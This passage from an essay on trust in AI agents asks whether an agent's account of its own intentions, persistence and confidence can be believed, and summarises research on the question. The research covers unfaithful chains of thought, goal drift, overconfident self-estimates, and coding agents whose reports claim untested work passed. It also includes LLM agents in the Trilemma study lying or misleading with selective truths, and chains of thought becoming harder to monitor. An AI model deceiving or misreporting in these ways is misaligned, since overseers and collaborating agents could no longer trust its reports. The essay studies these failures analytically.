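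Fernandes and Sardinha think speech made the agent seem like a partner making commitments, which it then broke. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the announcements gave players a true belief about what the agent intended, but players wrongly inferred that the intention would persist. One player in the text group noticed that the agent announced one thing and did another, and began watching its actions instead of its messages. A player with the silent agent wrote that the two had become friends, although that agent changed its intentions in the same way. If speech made these changes easier to notice, the lower ratings were more accurate. But only ten people heard the agent speak, and they may simply have disliked its synthetic voice.

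An agent can also reveal how well it judges its own performance. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), when a robot failed to grasp an object, people trusted it more if it showed that it was aware of the failure. Partial awareness increased trust about as much as full awareness. One plausible reason is that a robot that notices its failures is more likely to know what it can do. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured only trust in the robot and how intelligent people thought it was.

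### What a trust score leaves out

Winikoff's six statements covered whether the system works well, is predictable, is reliable, is safe to rely on, makes the participant wary and does better than a human novice. None was about persistence (whether the system would finish what it had started) or self-confidence (whether it thought itself able to do the task). Predictability comes closest to persistence, but a cleaning robot that always leaves its current job for the lobby when somebody reports a spill is entirely predictable and still not persistent.

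Trust can also rise because people feel that they understand a system, whether or not they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote for charts of how an AI system reaches its results. Among 128 people, these explanations raised trust by 0.39 standard deviations. Statistically, people's sense of understanding accounted for 0.239 of the 0.255-point increase. Someone who misread the chart but felt well informed would have contributed as much to this result as someone who read it correctly.

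Questionnaires are even less dependable when the trustor is a language model. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' reported trust in another model with their behaviour, measured by how much money they invested with that partner and how easily it persuaded them. Reported trust had either little correlation with behaviour or a strongly negative one. A few friendly messages made GPT-4o report much more "faith" in its partner. The three models are now old, but the result is a good reason to look at a model's choices as well as its questionnaire answers.

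More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, show how to measure appropriate reliance, though their experiment didn't involve explanations. They gave seven language models 324 scenarios, in each of which a model made three decisions, such as whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The rules specified every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice and how much worse any other choice was:

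regret = Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h)

Q\*(h, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a after history h and then choosing as well as possible. V\*(h) is the lowest expected cost available at that point.

The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. Other models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but chose the wrong level of protection. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract if the partner failed. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after success and a still more protective one after failure. A questionnaire might have shown only that the model's trust fell after the failure, as it should, and not that the model was too cautious after both outcomes.

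Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. This corrected some errors but led to new ones, so an experiment should measure both a trustor's beliefs and its choices.

### An experiment to measure each belief

Such an experiment could be set in the office building. Participants would plan the delivery robot's route on many simulated nights, with different cleaning robots as Y. The experimenters would set each cleaning robot's ability, persistence and self-confidence separately, so that one might be strong enough for the door but doubt that it was, for example, while another might be confident but too weak.

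*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) distinguishes between telling people an agent's current state, its reasoning and its future intentions. Similarly, one group here would learn Y's goal, another what would make Y stop, and a third Y's own estimate of how likely it was to open the door. A fourth group would get an irrelevant message of the same length, to test whether length alone does harm, and a fifth would get no message. Some participants could also ask their own contrastive questions, so that the answers addressed alternatives they had in mind.

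At half past one, before choosing a route, participants would answer these questions with a percentage:

| Belief | Question |
|---|---|
| Competence | If Y tries to open the door, how likely is it to succeed? |
| Willingness | How likely is it that Y now intends to open the door at ten past two? |
| Persistence | If Y intends this now, how likely is it to keep that intention until then? |
| Self-confidence | What chance would Y give itself of opening the door? |
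| Circumstances | If Y opens the door, how likely is it to be open at a quarter past two? |

Learning what would make Y stop should change participants' answers about Y's persistence but not their answers about its competence. If every answer rose together, the message would probably have created a good general impression of Y without telling people much about it. On some nights, a spill report would arrive after participants had answered, to test whether Y persisted. Another group would choose routes without answering the questions, since the questions themselves might make people think harder about Y.

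The experimenters would then compare the answers with how the robots behaved. Suppose half the robots keep their intention on 95% of nights and the other half on only 50%, and that people who receive no message estimate 70% for all of them. One message raises the estimate to 90% for every robot. Another leads people to estimate 90% for the more persistent robots and 55% for the less persistent ones. The first message produces the highest average trust but the least accurate estimates, with an average squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.051 for no message and 0.0025 for the second message.

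The effect on people's choices could be larger still. Suppose they judge everything else about the robots correctly, with the same values for the other factors and for each outcome as in the earlier examples, and always choose the route that looks better to them. With no message, they always take the courtyard and do an average of 0.6 a night worse than with the best choice. With the first message, they always take the corridor, and the average shortfall rises to 2.5. With the second message, they take the corridor only for the steady robots, which is the best choice every time.

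## Whether an agent's account of itself can be believed

At half past one the cleaning robot, Y, tells the delivery robot, X, that it intends to open the corridor door at ten past two, that only a spill in the lobby would stop it, and that it expects to manage the door nine times in ten. If these claims are true, X has what it needs to form beliefs about Y's willingness, persistence and self-confidence. But the message is testimony, so it supports those beliefs only as far as X trusts Y as a source. If X already doubted Y, it may have just as much reason to doubt the message.

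The objection has less force against agents like Winikoff's, because a separate algorithm derives their explanations from the goals and conditions that select their actions. X has to trust the algorithm, but the agent cannot slant the answer. But when an agent's actions come from a language model, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, its plan, running commentary and final report are all text from the same process whose behaviour they describe.

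### Trust in a source

In *Information sources*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Sapienza analyse how strongly X should hold a belief it gets from someone else. They consider three main factors: how competent and reliable X thinks the source is on the subject, how certain the source is, and how sure X is that the information came from that source. For example, when Y reports on its own motor, Y may be a poor judge of it, Y may be guessing, or somebody else may have sent the message over Y's radio.

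Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues, in *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, separate a source's sincerity from its competence, which can vary by subject. They also model how the quality of the information changes trust in the source. Suppose Y says it will open the door and X finds it shut. X should trust Y's next message less, but how much less depends on the cause. If Y's motor failed, X should doubt Y's estimates of its own strength but can still believe its reports about its battery. If Y never meant to open the door, X should doubt everything Y says about its plans.

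Telling X the truth is itself a task that X delegates to Y, so X needs beliefs about Y's ability and willingness to do it. If those beliefs come from Y's claim that it is honest and knows itself well, X needs a reason to believe that claim too, and so on.

Observation can stop this regress, since X can see whether the door is open with nothing but its own sensors. That comes too late for tonight, but X can compare what Y said on past nights with what Y then did. Suppose Y keeps its intention on 70% of nights. It promised beforehand to stay on 95% of those nights, but also on 30% of the nights when it left. After such a promise, the chance that Y persists is:

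(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.88

With the earlier values for the other factors, X's degree of trust rises from 0.54 to 0.68, just above the two thirds at which the corridor becomes better than the courtyard. If Y made the same promise every night, the promise would not change the 0.7. X needs to know only how often Y's promises and conduct have coincided, not whether Y is honest.

Such a record is useful only if Y hasn't changed. If Y is a robot, a software update may make X's record of it out of date. An agent might also be accurate for months to gain X's trust and then exploit that trust, like the trust-based defectors in Han and colleagues' simulation.

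X could ask a third party, such as the building's scheduling system. That ends the regress only if the third party has observed Y directly. Otherwise, it adds another link to the chain of trust. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such chains in teams of coding agents and compares them with Thompson's point that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers that produced it, which the user can't inspect. When one agent designs a program and another writes the code, the developer who uses the code also relies on the designing agent, often without rereading the design.

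### Reasons that did not produce the action

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Twelve models whose weights anyone can download answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint for 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale for 89.9%, the highest. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same kinds of hint.

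Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method. Another of Young's results is more troubling for X, because Y's message to X is more like a model's answer than its reasoning. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers.

A model can also write down a consideration that had no effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test of 16 models that removes one step of the reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed for fewer than 18% of steps. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, it changed for 74% to 88% of steps on five of the six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A step that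 can be removed without changing the answer is poor evidence of what would change the model's choice, though it isn't necessarily false, since a good argument can survive the loss of one premise.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests why this happens. A model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, without access to the process behind its choice. Asking for an explanation may also influence the choice, so a question from X at half past one could change the plan X is asking about. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. X might therefore learn more from Y's reasoning about how to clean eleven rooms on one battery than from Y's reasons for picking one of two doors.

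If Y gives a false reason for opening the door, it can mislead X even on a night when Y does open it. Suppose Y says it opens the door to mop the floor. X will then expect Y to stay away once the day staff have mopped. If Y is in fact following an old timetable, it will come anyway, and X will have taken the courtyard route unnecessarily.

X mostly wants an explanation to help predict what the agent will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' accounts of themselves do this. They measured behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and asked each model to predict its own rates under different conditions. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking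 them about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted their own rates just as well, at 0.28.

The models' answers seem to reflect some knowledge of AI systems but hardly any additional knowledge of themselves. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better in this respect. Where a high rate would be harmful, the models also gave flattering estimates of their own rates, about 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general.

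Two agents can also give the same reason and then act differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents played a cooperation game and explained why they did or didn't apologise to their partner. When an agent had just defected and explained this choice as an attempt to repair trust, what the two players did next still differed considerably between models.

Blandfort and Pawar tested general tendencies, but Y's message is about a plan for one night. An agent may well describe a plan it has just made more accurately than it describes its habits.

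### Intentions that do not last

Even if Y describes its plan correctly, it may not stick to it. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal *goal drift*. Arike and colleagues measured this in *Technical Report* (2025) with a simulated investment fund. For example, a language model runs the fund with instructions to maximise profit while it receives news and messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. All the agents tested tended to drift more when such pressure lasted a long time, partly because they became more likely to copy patterns from their own history.

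Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations.

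The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some models identified the goal correctly but still failed to pursue it. In a version where the goal changed partway through, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. If such a model told X its goal, X would have a true belief about the goal but would still be wrong to count on the model.

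More recent agents keep to their goal through much longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. Goal retention, which measures whether an agent is still working on what the user asked for, was between 96% and 100%. Agents followed their original plans less closely towards the end of large builds. For GPT-6.1 Sol, adherence to the plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. These builds were difficult because they were long, whereas the investment fund was difficult because the agent was under pressure to do something else.

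A change of plan matters more to X than to someone who wants a finished game. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' stated plans with logs of what they did in 2,646 real coding sessions, and found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan was unrelated to whether the developer later changed its code, so many of the departures were probably harmless. But X is relying on the agent to open one particular door, and if the agent abandons that step, a clean building doesn't help X.

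Averages can also hide rare breakdowns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A cleaning robot that failed in this way might give X the same assurance every evening, keep its intention for a month, and then spend a whole night circling the lobby.

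### Confidence that does not match ability

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 coding tasks. Separate copies of each model then estimated the chance that its attempts would succeed. These were the averages:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
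| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence usually fell during the work, but it fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed. A copy that saw the finished solution was far too confident.

X could correct a steady exaggeration if it had a long enough record. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't help anyone tell which attempts will fail. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the model's final estimate was higher for the successful one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Likewise, if Y reports a 90% chance every night and the door is open in time on 54% of nights, X can learn to read 90 as 54, but that only gives X the success rate it already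 had from its log.

Asking several models doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. Before the work began, the three models made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Telling the copies to look for bugs in the finished solution, rather than just judge it, made their estimates more realistic, though still too high.

Smaller models may be worse at predicting their own success, which matters for a robot that has to run a small model on board. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Overconfidence also affects whether models delegate. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose between answering a question and delegating it, and every model kept more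 questions than it could solve.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) comes closer to Y's situation because it covers eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks through a body. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success, and after finishing they still overestimated how much they had completed. Their judgments of progress got worse as tasks went on, possibly because they had to check whether earlier results still held as well as whether each new action had worked. Similarly, if the guard shut the door behind Y, Y might sincerely tell X that it was still open.

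Training can improve these reports. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches the eventual result. In text-based environments, a fairly small model trained this way gained a useful early sense of which tasks it would fail, but not of which attempts at the same task would fail. Y might similarly learn to warn X about heavy doors, but not about the particular nights when it will fail with a door it can usually manage.

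### True statements that mislead

In all these cases Y may be sincere but unreliable about itself. But an agent can also mislead others to serve its goals, even without saying anything false. Mirsky and colleagues observe that selectively disclosing true facts can change a listener's decision. Suppose Y tells X on a Friday that it has opened the corridor door every Thursday this year, but doesn't mention that its Friday round leaves out the corridor. X then waits at a door that Y won't open.

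In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) set up a simulated company in which language-model agents had to divide tasks among their employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in private messages that they didn't want to work with Bob, who had repeatedly harassed people and made sexist comments. One of them had to work with him. Their agents could read the messages and had instructions not to reveal private information, while the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons.

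Of 140 agents using seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was especially well suited to the other task. Another 66 made only true statements but misled the others by presenting a real consideration as if it were the deciding one. The remaining 28 deceived nobody, and most of them declined to explain.

Before making the claim, 20 of the 41 agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was false. In a further test, telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf did not reduce false claims, but more agents made them without first acknowledging that they were false.

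In another version, a colleague, George, asked for Alice's help at four o'clock, the only time Bob could meet. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used the appointment with George as a fixed commitment that kept Alice from working with Bob. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually asked George to move the appointment.

Taraz and colleagues deliberately removed most of the honest options, and they don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere. X's situation is often easier. If Y doesn't know that X exists, as can happen in weak delegation, it can't choose its actions to mislead X, and a log of its past rounds is free of this problem. Once Y knows that X reads its messages, X has to consider what Y might gain by sending them.

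### Checking an account against other evidence

X can test Y's message before deciding whether to believe it. It can compare the message with Y's behaviour, for example by using a policy graph, or with records that Y didn't write.

The software that runs a coding agent logs each of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports mentioned an average of only 9.4% of the logged actions. A short report of a long job must omit most of it, but some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, though it had never run any. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. If Y skipped the corridor, its report might likewise describe the round it had planned to make.

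Whoever checks an agent's account of itself has to be competent too. A language model found support for 66 of 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, while a human reader found support for only 36.

An agent's record can be a better guide to its behaviour than its own account. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results and asked them to predict their behaviour in new conditions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what the models did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same results, reached 0.28. The average behaviour of other models predicted better still, at 0.53, but it was useless in one test of whether agents follow a policy, where models differed widely. X can therefore start from what robots like Y usually do, but it needs Y's own log where robots differ.

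The staff could also give Y a reason to be honest. Mirsky and colleagues mention mechanism design, the study of rules under which an agent does best by reporting truthfully. For example, the staff could penalise Y by the square of the difference between its stated chance of opening the door and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If Y thinks its chance is 0.6, it minimises the expected penalty by saying 0.6. This works only if Y cares about the penalty, and it doesn't help with a robot that wrongly thinks its chance is 0.9.

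Finally, the staff could study Y's internal activity, as interpretability researchers do to find out what a model is doing and why. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has become more urgent for Anthropic because models may now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, fewer tasks may be hard enough to force them to reason in writing.

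Anthropic already uses production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But in December 2026 Lindsey's team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For X, such a reading would be another source whose accuracy someone has to test against behaviour. Its advantage over Y's message is that Y didn't compose it for X.

### Whether language models intend or believe anything

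A sceptic might say that a language model has no intentions or beliefs to report. Unlike a BDI agent, it has no component designed to store them. If Y is a language model, then X's belief that Y intends to open the door could be false even if Y reliably opens it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised the view that describing an agent in terms of goals and intentions is justified if it helps predict the agent's behaviour. Taraz and colleagues are more cautious. They call an agent deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, and they leave intent out of the definition. But by "systematically" they mean in a goal-directed way, so they still attribute a goal to the agent. Their experiment with George's appointment shows why this is useful. Someone who had only seen agents ask George to move the appointment would expect them to do so again, but someone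 who knew that an agent's goal was to keep Alice away from Bob could predict that it might leave the appointment where it was.

By the same standard, a mental term can fit poorly. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested named the new goal and bought stocks that served it, but kept old stocks that didn't. If X says that such a model intends to maximise profit, X can predict what it will buy but not that it will keep the old stocks. X would predict its behaviour better by saying that the goal governs only its new purchases.

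Y's beliefs about its own ability need similar care, because its words and choices can conflict. If Y reports a 90% chance of opening a heavy door but always leaves that door to another robot, X can predict Y better by assuming that it doubts itself. If Y instead tries the doors it says it can open and skips the others, X has good reason to say that Y believes it can open the ones it tries. This wouldn't show that Y has experiences or could betray X in Baier's sense, but X doesn't need to settle either question to choose between the corridor and the courtyard.
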